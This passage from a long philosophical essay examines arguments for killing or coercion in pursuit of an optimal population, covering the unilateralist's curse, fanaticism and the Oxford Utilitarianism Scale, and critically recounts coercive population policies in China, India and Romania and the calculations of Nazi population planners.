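Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what one had reason to believe before making it, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. They call this "disciplined skepticism". Suppose that, from everything known about such plans, a mass killing for the sake of a better world has an expected value of −100, with a standard deviation of 20. Someone then makes a detailed calculation for one particular plan. Its error has a standard deviation of 60, and it gives the plan a value of +20. The weights are proportional to 1/20² and 1/60², or 9 to 1, so

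corrected estimate = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −88

The calculation has improved the plan's prospects only slightly. The corrected estimate would have been positive only if the calculation had given a value above +900.

The problem gets worse when people consider many plans. The table uses the same numbers, on the assumption that the plans' values and the calculation errors are independent of one another.

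| Plans considered | Average calculated value of the best-looking plan | Average true value of that plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 10 | −3 | −90 |
| 100 | **+59** | −84 |
| 1,000 | **+105** | −79 |

If enough people look for a reason to kill, some will find a calculation that supports it, even if they are all honest and every plan is a disaster. In practice, people who stand to gain the victims' land or jobs will probably make errors that favour the plan, which makes the true position worse than in the table.

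The result depends on the −100 and on how confident one is about it. With a standard deviation of 200 instead of 20, the corrected estimate would be about +10, and the plan would look worth carrying out. But there are good grounds for confidence in the −100, because the victims are nearly certain to lose their remaining lives, while the benefits depend on forecasts about technology, birth rates and the survivors' behaviour. Greaves's calculations show how sensitive an optimum is to the assumptions behind it. Earlier planners could have thought their case was different from all those before it, just as a planner may now.

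### When several people could act alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe another way for well-meaning people to do harm by mistake. Several people can each carry out some plan without the others' agreement. All of them want what is best for everyone, and they judge the plan independently. If the plan is bad and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of N people acts is

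1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people independently assess a plan and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With fifty people, it is about 92 per cent. The person who acts is whoever made the most favourable estimate, and that person has probably made the largest error in the plan's favour.

One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one favourable judgement was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The problem is worse for acts that people can't undo, of which killing is the clearest case, because someone who decides against such an act today can still decide to do it tomorrow.

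A single ruler who reconsiders the same question every year faces a similar danger. If each year's error were independent, a ruler who reconsidered a bad plan for ten years would also have a 40 per cent chance of carrying it out, because being convinced once is enough. The same person's errors are likely to resemble one another, so the real figure would be lower.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less ready to act alone. They can share their evidence, or demand a more favourable estimate before acting. In one version of their model, if only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead when the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people the threshold should be 0.54 standard deviations of the errors in their estimates, and with four it should be 1. People can also hold a vote, or imagine how one would go, and abide by the result even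 if they privately disagree.

This advice protects potential victims only if most of the others oppose the killing. The proposal also applies to people who could block a plan alone, since a lone veto can be as mistaken as a lone action. If nearly every official in a government favours a massacre, an officer who could stop it would have a reason to defer to them. A vote among everyone affected might be no better. On the invented curve, removing two billion people benefits the other eight billion, who could outvote the two billion. In the model, everyone is judging the common good, which is hard to believe of people voting on whether to kill others for their own benefit.

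Bostrom and colleagues discuss the objection that much progress has come from mavericks, and a critic's essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes their concession that history doesn't clearly support their principle. One hard case Bostrom and colleagues raise is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. Even if the objection holds for leaks and inventions, it gives little support to mass killing, because other people can answer a leaked document or reject a new theory but can't reverse a death.

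Knutsson mentions a more speculative argument that relies on a controversial view of decision-making. A person who decides to kill everyone to promote their own values gets some evidence that similar people elsewhere, perhaps on distant planets, will do the same for theirs. If there are enough such people, this evidence can make the decision look much worse. Few people will find this as persuasive as the 40 per cent figure, because it depends on agents nobody has observed.

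### Tiny chances of vast value

A planner can get round these corrections by adding a remote possibility to the calculation. Suppose the corrected estimate is −88, but the killing has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a future worth 10¹⁵ units. Multiplying that probability by that value adds 1,000 units of expected value, so the plan now scores +912. A possibility that will almost certainly not occur has changed the result from negative to positive.

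Philosophers call the willingness to follow such sums fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero, a gamble with that chance of a prize is better than any certain modest benefit if the prize is large enough. In the paper's main example, someone can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research that has almost no chance of success but might allow infinitely many blissful lives. Maximising expected value favours the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

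Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive but defends it, arguing that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Studies have found that many people think an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm is no worse than one with no risk, and that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million.

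He also gives an argument that originates with Nicholas Beckstead. Saving one life for certain seems worse than a 99.9999 per cent chance of saving ten billion. A slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more people seems better still, and one can keep making this kind of exchange. After about 14 million exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every exchange was an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving one person for certain.

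One could resist by saying that at some point no prize can make up for a further drop in probability. This would follow, for instance, if the value of an outcome had a ceiling. Wilkinson grants that this may seem a small concession, but he argues that people who reject fanaticism face worse problems elsewhere. If there is a ceiling, the value a new life adds can depend on how much value history already contains. A decision today could then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which is the same objection raised against the average view.

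Christian Tarsney suggests a middle position in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He argues that a general refusal to take such gambles conflicts with very plausible principles, including that preferences shouldn't be circular. But he thinks people who dislike fanaticism can decline to rank the certain benefit against the remote prize. Someone who refuses to kill for a one-in-a-trillion chance then needn't be making a mistake. This position gives less protection than one might want, because it doesn't clearly condemn someone who takes the gamble.

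Even a fanatic should doubt the planner's sum, because it includes only one remote possibility. The killing might also prevent a wonderful future, for example by starting a war that ends civilisation. If the chance of that is also one in a trillion, it subtracts 1,000 units and the total returns to −88. If it is two in a trillion, the total falls to −1,088. The result depends on which of two minute probabilities is larger, and nobody can measure either. A mass killing seems more likely to damage humanity's prospects than to improve them, since it destroys trust and invites revenge. But that is a judgement about probabilities, and a fanatic who came to think the opposite even slightly more likely would have to support the killing.

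Wilkinson's reply to Bradley Monton also works less well when the gamble involves killing people. Monton argues that maximising expected value is a poor policy for people who live only once, because they won't get enough chances for a very unlikely gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, and if they all take such gambles, some will eventually succeed. That is a reasonable defence of funding long-shot research, where each failure costs a little money, but each failed gamble on mass killing would leave a great many people dead, and one that killed everyone would leave nobody on Earth to try again. Wilkinson does think the universe plausibly contains infinitely many other decision-makers, but this is a lot to rely on when people's lives are at stake.

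### Maximising what nobody can measure

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more practical warning in "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous" in September 2022. He was writing for supporters of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. He argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is sure of having chosen the right thing. People disagree deeply about what makes the world better and can't measure it reliably, so pursuing any one version of it above all else is likely to damage things that matter.

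Karnofsky thought effective altruists had mostly avoided the danger because they were moderate in practice. Two weeks later, David Manheim replied in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal* (2022) that the movement doesn't require maximising at all, and that too much maximising was already doing damage. Two months after that, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to the movement, was later convicted of fraud. Karnofsky became more worried and less reassured by people's moderation. In a Vox interview, excerpted in *How to reform effective altruism after SBF Vox interview*, he called doing the most good possible "a good idea in moderation".

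Ord also says, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that even for a utilitarian, trying to go from most of the good one can do to the maximum generally brings diminishing returns. The invented curve shows the same pattern. Going from ten billion people to nine billion raises the total from 200 to 243, and going on to eight billion adds only another 13.

Moderation alone is therefore not enough, since it would only persuade the planner to kill one billion people instead of two. Karnofsky's warning is more useful as advice to care about several things at once. Someone who also values honesty, loyalty and not harming people, and doesn't treat these as mere means to a larger total, will reject the plan before comparing eight billion with nine. A strict utilitarian can't value them except as means, but can still accept the warning as a guide to behaviour, since it resembles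 Hare's advice. The impossibility theorems about population rankings give the planner another reason to heed the warning.

### People who are willing to do harm

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to doubt someone who proposes killing for the greater good and claims to care more about humanity than squeamish people do. Earlier psychologists had mostly studied utilitarian thinking through trolley cases, and several studies had found that people who approved of sacrificing one person to save more tended to score higher on psychopathic traits. This was puzzling, since utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone and psychopaths care mainly about themselves.

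Kahane and colleagues suspected that the trolley cases measured only half of utilitarianism, so they developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which asks people how far they agree with nine statements. Five concern impartial beneficence, the idea that people should help strangers as much as those close to them, even at great personal sacrifice. The other four concern instrumental harm, or hurting innocent people as a means to a better result. One of these is that political oppression should be used temporarily if nothing else would secure people's happiness, which is close to the argument for a target population.

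| Trait in the general public | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | higher | lower |
| Identification with all humanity | higher | lower |
| Concern for future generations | higher | lower |
| Psychopathic traits, below the clinical level | – | higher |
| Religiosity | higher | – |

In the general public, willingness to sacrifice innocent people turned out to be independent of how much someone cares for strangers. People who accepted such sacrifices more readily tended to care less about future generations, although future generations are the usual excuse for a target population. But among moral philosophers, the two attitudes were closely correlated. Singer took the test after its publication and scored "predictably highly", according to *The Disunity of Utilitarian Psychology*.

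These are correlations between questionnaire answers, and they don't show that any particular person who accepts instrumental harm is callous. They also don't count against utilitarianism, which could be true no matter who finds it attractive. But they matter for the unilateralist's curse, because in that model everyone involved wants what is best for all. If a dozen people have the power to carry out a mass killing, the one most willing to use it may be the one who cares least about the victims. A utilitarian who feels unusually comfortable with such a plan should take that as a warning that they may care too little about the people it would kill.

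### When the calculation is reliable

All these reasons weaken as the calculation becomes more reliable. In the earlier example, the corrected estimate was −88 because the calculation's error had a standard deviation of 60. If a better method cut this to 9, the corrected estimate for a calculated value of +20 would rise almost to zero, and any further improvement would make it positive. The unilateralist's curse would disappear if only one person could act, and fanatical gambles would be unnecessary if the benefits were likely. Knutsson stipulates all of these conditions in Suboptimal Paradise, so the only question left is whether the killing would be right.

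No real planner is close to that position, so a utilitarian who takes human error seriously should almost never support a mass killing, and should want firm laws and habits that make one hard to carry out. But on this view the planner's fault is recklessness. If he acted on a bad calculation and the outcome happened to be the best available, a two-level utilitarian would have to conclude that he deserved blame for the decision but had done the right thing, and that the people he killed had no complaint beyond his recklessness.

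Some consequentialists avoid this result by treating good rules as more than guidelines. Rule consequentialists, as Bostrom and colleagues explain, judge an act by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Those rules would surely include one against killing innocent people, so breaking it would be wrong even on the rare occasion when doing so produced the best outcome. There might still be an exception for catastrophes, but letting people kill whenever they calculated that it was for the best would be a terrible rule, because people make mistakes. On this view the killing is wrong in itself and not just unwise, but the view rejects premise 4, since the right act is no longer always the one with the best outcome.

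## Governments that set population targets

The planners in the last few examples were hypothetical, but several twentieth-century governments did set population targets and push their citizens towards them. These governments tried to change the number of births, not to kill people already alive, so they acted on a milder version of premise 5.

### Arguments for coercion

Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought having children worked in much the same way, since parents decide how many to have and everyone shares the crowding. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He had in mind measures like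 taxes and parking meters, which make a choice expensive without forbidding it.

The comparison is loose, because parents pay most of the cost of their children, and children, unlike a herdsman's cows, can grow up to improve the resources they share. Other writers supported much harsher coercion than parking meters. In *The Population Bomb*, also from 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich defended a proposal to sterilise every Indian man with three or more children as "coercion in a good cause", and regretted that the United States had not backed it.

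In *Living on a lifeboat* (1974), Hardin turned to food aid and immigration. Fifty people sit in a lifeboat with room for sixty, and a hundred more are swimming around it. If the passengers take everyone in, the boat sinks. If they take ten, they lose their safety margin and have to choose which ten. Hardin advised them to take nobody.

Hardin argued against a world food bank on the grounds that when a poor country outgrows its land, a bad harvest cuts the population back to what the land can feed. Food aid prevents this, he argued, so the population grows again from a higher level and the next shortage is bigger. He compared aid to the catch on a ratchet, which lets a wheel turn only one way, and expected the process to end in total collapse. He treated famine deaths as a useful correction, which brings him closer to the argument for removing people than his 1968 essay did.

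The ratchet works only if people who survive a famine go on having large families. Hardin illustrated the danger with Colombia, Venezuela, Ecuador, Morocco, Thailand, Pakistan and the Philippines. He put their combined population at 210 million, doubling every 21 years. At that rate they would now have nearly 1.2 billion people, but they have a little under 600 million because birth rates fell in all seven. Hardin acknowledged that trends might change, but thought growth would probably slow faster in the rich countries than in the poor ones.

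The economist Amartya Sen replied to Hardin and Ehrlich in a 1994 essay in The New York Review of Books. He called their approach "override", because an authority overrides the family's decision. He contrasted it with "collaboration", in which governments provide schools, health care and contraceptives and let parents decide. Sen counted it as override, even without police involvement, when a government cuts schools and clinics to pay for family planning, because people then get only the opportunities that planners want them to take.

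Sen first denied that there was an emergency. Between 1979–81 and 1991–93, food production per person rose by 23 per cent in India and 39 per cent in China. Food had also become cheaper relative to other goods, which suggests that farmers could have grown more if they had found buyers. Production per person fell by 6 per cent in Africa, but Sen blamed this mainly on war and misrule. He denied an emergency in food supply, but he took the long-run threat to the environment seriously.

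He also doubted that force worked better than schooling. The southern Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu relied on voluntary programmes during the first years of China's one-child policy.

| Children per woman | 1979 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Kerala | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Tamil Nadu | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Kerala had built up its schools over generations. In 1991, 86 per cent of women there could read, compared with 68 per cent in China. A government without such schools could not have matched Kerala's results in twelve years. The comparison refutes the claim that a poor population will have small families only if forced to, but it doesn't prove that voluntary methods are always as fast.

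### China's ideal of 700 million

Mao Zedong complained in 1957 that China had plans for producing cloth, tables and steel but no plan for producing people, and in the 1970s his government made one. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, show that coercion began before the one-child policy of 1980, where many accounts date its start. In 1971 the State Council set a target of cutting annual population growth from 2.5 per cent to 1 per cent in cities and 1.5 per cent in the countryside by 1975. Under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", officials made couples marry later, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in the city or three in the country.

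Local birth planners kept records of women's contraceptives and menstrual cycles to catch unauthorised pregnancies early. Some factories had birth quotas. By the end of the decade, fertility had fallen from nearly six children per woman to 2.7 or 2.8.

These targets were rates of growth, with no claim about how many Chinese people there should ultimately be. That claim came from control theory, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to steer machines. In the mid-1970s, the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder and a colleague published a paper on how to steer a population from its present age structure to a desired one as quickly as possible. If p(a, t) is the number of people aged a at time t, μ(a) is the death rate at that age and u(t) is the number of births, the standard equations for such a problem are

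∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂a = −μ(a) × p

p(0, t) = u(t)

The first equation describes people growing older and dying, and the second describes newcomers entering at age zero. Neither includes what parents want. The planner can't change the death rates and can only choose u, within fixed limits. In problems of this type, the fastest route usually keeps u at one of its limits. If the population is supposed to shrink, this means holding births at the lowest permitted level for as long as possible.

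Song Jian, a leading Chinese missile scientist, came across Olsder's work on a visit to Europe and applied similar methods to China. The country already had almost a billion people, but he and his colleagues estimated from food, water and economic prospects that the ideal population in about a hundred years would be 650 to 700 million. They projected that the population would pass 3 billion by 2050 if women kept having three children each. They therefore recommended lowering fertility to one child for every couple by 1985 and keeping it there for decades.

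The alarming projection was misleading even then, since fertility had halved in ten years to below three children per woman. The optimum was also poorly founded. Song had borrowed from the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*, and Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that he modified its work "boldly and arbitrarily". She also argues that the prestige of defence science helped him persuade China's leaders between 1978 and 1980 that his solution was the only one. In September 1980, the Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child.

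It is hard to say how much difference the figure of 700 million made. According to Whyte and colleagues, the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song's projections, because it wanted income per head to grow faster. But the official aim of staying below 1.2 billion people in 2000 didn't require such a limit. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, cites a 1985 calculation by John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh that two well-spaced children per couple would have been enough. Only Song's far lower ideal for 2080 required close to one child per couple. His optimum probably didn't start the policy, but it gave the leaders a reason to reject a milder one.

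### How officials enforced the limit

Whyte and colleagues give official figures for birth-control operations, in millions. The sterilisations in the first three rows are of women only.

| Year | Abortions | Sterilisations | IUD insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 1973 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| 1979 | 7.9 | 5.3 | – |
| 1983 | **14.4** | **20.7** | **17.8** |

Not all of these operations were forced, but a sudden rise of this size during a government campaign is hard to explain by free choice. The anthropologist Steven Mosher found that officials in a Guangdong village in 1979–80 had confined dozens of pregnant women for days or weeks, haranguing them until they agreed to abortions. Fertility dropped in 1980, but despite the campaign it rose again and fluctuated for most of the decade, partly because a new marriage law had made it easier to marry young.

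After the 1983 campaign, the government let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. It also began to judge local officials by their birth figures, and an official who missed the target could lose a promotion no matter how well the local economy was doing. Parents who broke the rules paid fines that Goodkind puts at two to seven years' income. In Vietnam, which had a two-child policy, the usual fine was two to seven months' income.

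The limit fell especially hard on girls. About 105 or 106 boys are normally born for every 100 girls. China's censuses recorded ratios of about 108 in 1982, 111 in 1990, 117 in 2000 and 118 in 2010, as couples who wanted a son used ultrasound scans to decide which pregnancies to end. Some daughters were missing from the registers because their parents had hidden them, and others had died. Girls usually survive infancy better than boys, but Sen gives infant death rates of 33 per thousand for girls and 28 for boys. South Korea had a similar ratio at birth around 1990 without a one-child policy, so the policy wasn't the only cause. But a couple allowed only one child has more reason to make sure it is a boy.

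### The dispute over 400 million births

Chinese officials have often claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues trace the claim to a study that the birth-planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. China's birth rate fell from 37.0 per thousand people in 1950 to 33.4 in 1970, or 0.18 a year. The study projected that the rate would have kept falling at that pace, to about 28.4 in 1998, and counted the gap between projected and actual births as births prevented. This gave 338 million between 1970 and 1998. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, so that the policy was also credited with births prevented in the 1970s.

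To show how unrealistic the straight line was, Whyte and colleagues took the 16 countries whose birth rates had been closest to China's in 1970, such as Brazil, Thailand and South Korea. The average birth rate in these countries fell to about 22 per thousand by 1998 without compulsory birth planning. China's economy grew faster than theirs, so its birth rate would probably have fallen even further without compulsion. Whyte and colleagues call the 400 million figure "entirely bogus" and attribute most of the decline after 1980 to economic development.

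Goodkind points out that these critics never worked out what their own comparison implied. He projected China's population forward from 1970 as if its fertility had followed that of other countries. With Vietnam's fertility, China would have had 360 million more people in 2015, and with the average fertility of the critics' 16 countries it would have had 520 million more. He attributes 400 million of the 520 million to the one-child programme itself. He also argues that China's fertility fell below two children per woman two or three decades earlier than one would expect from its income.

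Goodkind has the better case about birth planning since 1970 as a whole. China was poor when it more than halved its fertility in ten years, under heavy pressure, and the children who were never born would by now have had children and grandchildren. But 400 million seems too high for the one-child policy alone, because Chinese families were already smaller than those in most of the 16 countries when the policy began.

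A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Goodkind thinks that without the penalties of the last 25 years, most mothers would have had two children instead of one and a half. At 17 million births a year, an extra half a child per mother adds about 140 million births over that period. Most of the rest of his figure must come from the 1980s, so it depends on how large families would have been then without the policy. The critics estimate the effect of the one-child policy at about 100 million.

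Neither side's figure shows whether preventing the births was good. Officials present each prevented birth as a gain, which supporters of the total view would dispute. A count of prevented births also leaves out what happened to the women officials forced to have abortions.

### A state that now wants more births

China moved to a two-child limit in 2016 and a three-child limit in 2021. The population began to fall in 2022, and about 7.9 million babies were born in 2025, less than half as many as in 2016. The government now pays parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. In January 2026, it began charging value added tax on contraceptives, which had been exempt for three decades.

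China still has 1.4 billion people, twice Song's optimum. If fertility stays as low as the UN expects, the population will fall to about 630 million by 2100, close to his optimum. The government once accepted his advice but now treats this prospect as a threat, mainly because so many of those people will be old. Song calculated how many people the country's resources could support, but gave far less weight to how a shrinking population would care for its elderly.

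### Sterilisation quotas in India

India had encouraged family planning since the 1950s, and aid donors pressed it to do more. According to a later article in The New York Review of Books, the international movement for population control contributed to a climate in which local staff bullied people into using contraceptives or being sterilised. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his causes.

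India's national population policy of April 1976 aimed to cut the birth rate from 35 to 25 per thousand by 1984. Karan Singh, the health minister, argued that waiting for education and economic development to lower the rate was not a practical solution. The policy offered men and women money to be sterilised, with more for those who stopped at two children, and allowed states to make sterilisation compulsory. Maharashtra's legislature passed a bill to do so, but it never came into force.

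Most of the compulsion came through quotas instead. The central government asked for 4.3 million sterilisations in 1976–77 and made part of its aid to the states depend on their results. Several states set much higher targets and divided them among districts, which divided them among policemen, clerks and schoolteachers. A teacher who didn't bring in enough people could lose his pay. Officials demanded sterilisation certificates from people who wanted a licence, a ration card or a plot of land after their slum was demolished. In Delhi, people who needed a certificate could pay someone poorer to have the operation. In November 1976, police surrounded the village of Uttawar in Haryana at night and took away men to be sterilised.

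| Year | Sterilisations in India (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1974–75 | 1.4 |
| 1975–76 | 2.7 |
| 1976–77 | **8.3** |
| 1977–78 | 0.9 |

About three-quarters of those sterilised in 1976–77 were men. The Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. An official with a quota gets the same credit for sterilising an old man or a bachelor as for sterilising a father of two who wants more children, although only sterilising the father is likely to prevent a birth soon. India carried out almost twice as many operations as its target, but that total was a poor measure of how much closer it had come to its target for births.

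Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost heavily, including in her own constituency. Her party won no seats in Uttar Pradesh or Bihar, two northern states where the sterilisation campaign had been harsh, but did well in the south, where it had mostly been milder. Sen treats the result as the only democratic test of compulsory birth control up to the time he wrote. Voters were also judging the arrests and the censorship, so the result doesn't measure their view of sterilisation alone, but it is better evidence of what people would accept than any claim about Asian traditions of obedience. Sen adds that the campaign made people suspicious of voluntary family planning too. Vasectomy rates never recovered, and later programmes mostly sterilised women.

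International approval continued after the Emergency. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, the UN's population award for 1983 went to Gandhi, by then back in office, and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's programme. China carried out 20.7 million sterilisations that year.

### Romania's target of thirty million

Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's Communist leader, wanted the country's population to grow from about 20 million to 30 million. Romania had legalised abortion in 1957, and it became the usual way of limiting a family because contraceptives were hard to get. By 1966, fertility had fallen to 1.9 children per woman. In October that year, Ceaușescu's government issued Decree 770, which banned abortion except for women over 45, women with at least four children, victims of rape or incest, and women whose lives were in danger. Shops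 stopped selling contraceptives, doctors examined women for pregnancy, and the secret police watched the hospitals.

The number of births rose from about 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967, and fertility reached 3.7 children per woman. Schools later had to teach these children in classes of more than forty, sometimes in three shifts a day. But people soon found ways round the decree. Richer women bought smuggled contraceptives or bribed doctors, while poorer women turned to dangerous illegal abortions. By the early 1980s fertility was back to about two. The government responded with stricter checks and, in 1985, began requiring women to have five children before they could have a legal abortion.

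More than 9,000 women died from unsafe abortions under the decree, according to official figures. In 1989, about 170 women died for every 100,000 live births, roughly ten times the rate in neighbouring countries. Around 100,000 children were living in state institutions, often cold, hungry and neglected. Most had living parents who could not afford to keep them or had never wanted them.

The revolutionary government repealed the decree on 26 December 1989, the day after it executed Ceaușescu. Maternal deaths fell by about half within a year. The number of abortions was very high at first, then fell as couples began to use contraception. Romania's population had peaked at about 23 million, but after years of low fertility and emigration, the 2021 census counted 19.05 million people, close to the 19.1 million counted in 1966. Twenty-three years of compulsion had greatly harmed women and children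 without having a lasting effect on the size of the population.

### What the target contributed

| | China | India | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | at most 1.2 billion people in 2000, and ideally 700 million by 2080 | 4.3 million sterilisations in 1976–77 | 30 million people |
| What officials policed | unauthorised births | operations | pregnancies |
| Result | 1.27 billion people in 2000 | 8.3 million sterilisations | a peak of 23 million people |
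| How coercion ended | gradual relaxation, from 2013 on | a lost election | a revolution |

A target gave officials something to count, and a reason to monitor women's periods or withhold a teacher's wages. National leaders could divide it into quotas and pass them down to people who had no say in whether the number made sense. Every family became a possible obstacle to meeting the target. A government that wants 4.3 million sterilisations gains from sterilising an unwilling patient, which does nothing for a government that wants couples to be able to choose.

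But targets alone don't produce abuse on this scale. Thailand and South Korea also set targets for slower population growth, and lowered fertility with mostly voluntary programmes. India kept sterilisation targets until 1996. Sen found that clinics in the worst-run northern states refused ordinary treatment to people who would not be sterilised. This was abuse, but the police no longer rounded up villagers. The difference was whether people could refuse, complain and vote. Indians voted out a coercive government within two years of the start of the Emergency. China's one-child limit lasted about 35 years and Romania's decree lasted 23, because people there could not vote out their governments.

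On this evidence, unchecked power explains more of the harm than the target does. China's leaders used force in the 1970s before anyone had given them an optimum, and Ceaușescu used it to raise the birth rate. Hardin recommended only coercion that a majority of the people affected had agreed to, which would have ruled out all three programmes. The Chinese and Romanian governments never sought that agreement, and Indians rejected their government's programme when they got the chance. Hardin's condition is still too weak, because a majority that already has the children it wants could vote to sterilise the rest.

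None of the three governments worked from a stated population axiology. China's leaders wanted more income per head, which looks a little like the average view, but they didn't say how to weigh that against happy lives that would never begin. India's ministers talked about poverty and the pace of development. Ceaușescu wanted workers and national strength, regardless of the effect on people's well-being. All three governments chose a number of future births and left out premise 1, whereas the German wartime planners counted people already alive as surplus.

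## Optimum population and visions of a perfect society in mass killing

During the Second World War, German planners in occupied eastern Europe calculated how many of the inhabitants they considered surplus. In 1991, Götz Aly and Susanne Heim argued in *Vordenker der Vernichtung* (translated as *Architects of Annihilation*) that these calculations helped bring about the murder of Europe's Jews. Hannah Arendt had thought the murders unique because the killers had no useful purpose in mind. Aly and Heim replied that the documents also show "utilitarian" aims. They meant aims useful to the German economy, a sense of the word that has little to do with utilitarianism as a moral theory.

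The planners were mostly young economists, statisticians, agronomists and regional planners. Many joined the Nazi party late or not at all, and gained influence through bodies such as Hermann Göring's Four-Year Plan authority, which prepared the economy for war. Heim and Aly (1994), in *The Holocaust and Population Policy*, name Peter-Heinz Seraphim, Werner Conze and Theodor Schieder among the scholars whose proposals linked rural overpopulation in eastern Europe with the removal of Jews.

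### A formula with three terms

According to the Claremont Review of Books' *A review of Architects of Annihilation*, the planners relied on a formula for the optimum population:

feeding capacity = population × standard of living

The idea of such an optimum predated Nazi rule and didn't necessarily involve killing. Paul Mombert discussed it in connection with birth control in his textbook *Bevölkerungslehre* (1929), and pointed out that anyone who wants the highest possible living standard can't also want a population that constantly presses against its food supply. He lost his university chair in 1933 because of his Jewish ancestry.

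An invented example shows how the formula produces a surplus.

| Feeding capacity | Standard of living | Population supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 2.5 | **40** |
| 100 | 4 | 25 |
| 125 | 2.5 | 50 |

Between the first row and the second, capacity does not fall and the population does not grow. Ten people become surplus because a planner wants the others to live better. The last row reaches the same standard by raising capacity by a quarter. The formula only relates the three quantities, and a planner still has to choose which one to change.

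The German planners ruled out two of the three. They feared that lowering living standards in Germany would lose the regime its support during the war, and raising capacity elsewhere needed money and time. Heim told Goldberg and Morris-Reich (1998), in *An interview with Dr. Susanne Heim*, that Germany refused to invest its capital in Polish industry and expected Poland to find the money. Otto Donner, an economist at the Four-Year Plan authority, thought that farming in eastern and south-eastern Europe would take years to improve. Aly and Heim conclude that the number of people soon became the only quantity the planners could still change.

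The formula also uses one standard of living for everyone, whereas the planners set different standards for different groups. Suppose a capacity of 100 units supports 20 Germans at a standard of 3 and 40 other people at a standard of 1. If the Germans are to have 4 each, they use 80 units, and the remaining 20 support only 20 of the others. The 20 people who become surplus all come from the group that already had only a third of what each German had. In 1941, the planners believed that Germany was short of one or two million workers while Europe contained 30 to 50 million "useless eaters".

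In Poland, the planners found a surplus of people even where there was enough to eat. They compared the number of people working on the land with the number needed at German levels of productivity, and concluded that half the people in Polish agriculture were superfluous. By this method, a village of a hundred farm workers that feeds itself well has fifty too many if German methods would need only fifty. The planners wanted to move some of these people into trade and crafts in the towns, and to make room for them by driving out the Jews who worked there.

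### From closed shops to starvation

The planners had already tried something similar in Vienna. In November 1938, the Austrian economics minister told Göring he intended to close 10,000 of 12,000 Jewish workshops and 4,000 of 5,000 Jewish shops. According to The Independent's *Architects of Annihilation by Götz Aly & Susanne Heim*, the young economists Rudolf Gater and Walter Emmerich applied the theory there, and Emmerich later ran economic policy for Hans Frank, the governor of central Poland.

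Taking away people's livelihoods made them poor, and officials then treated their poverty as a new economic problem. In Poland, the Germans forced Jews into ghettos where they could barely earn anything, and experts reported that keeping them alive would not pay even if they did forced labour. In 1941, the SS officer Höppner warned Adolf Eichmann that food might run short in the coming winter, and suggested that killing the Jews who couldn't work might be the most humane solution.

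Before any doctor had examined a patient, the planners also calculated how many psychiatric patients to kill. They assumed that ten Germans in every thousand were mentally ill, that five of those ten needed treatment, and that one of the five was incurable. That gave a target of one person in a thousand, or roughly 70,000 people.

The German plans for the Soviet Union most closely resemble the argument for a target population. From February 1941, officials under Göring's deputy Paul Körner prepared an economic strategy for the invasion that relied on about 30 million people starving so that Germans, and others whom the planners did not class as inferior, would have enough to eat. The officials calculated how much food there was, set a standard of living for one group, and planned to make up the shortfall through the deaths of another.

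### The case against Aly and Heim

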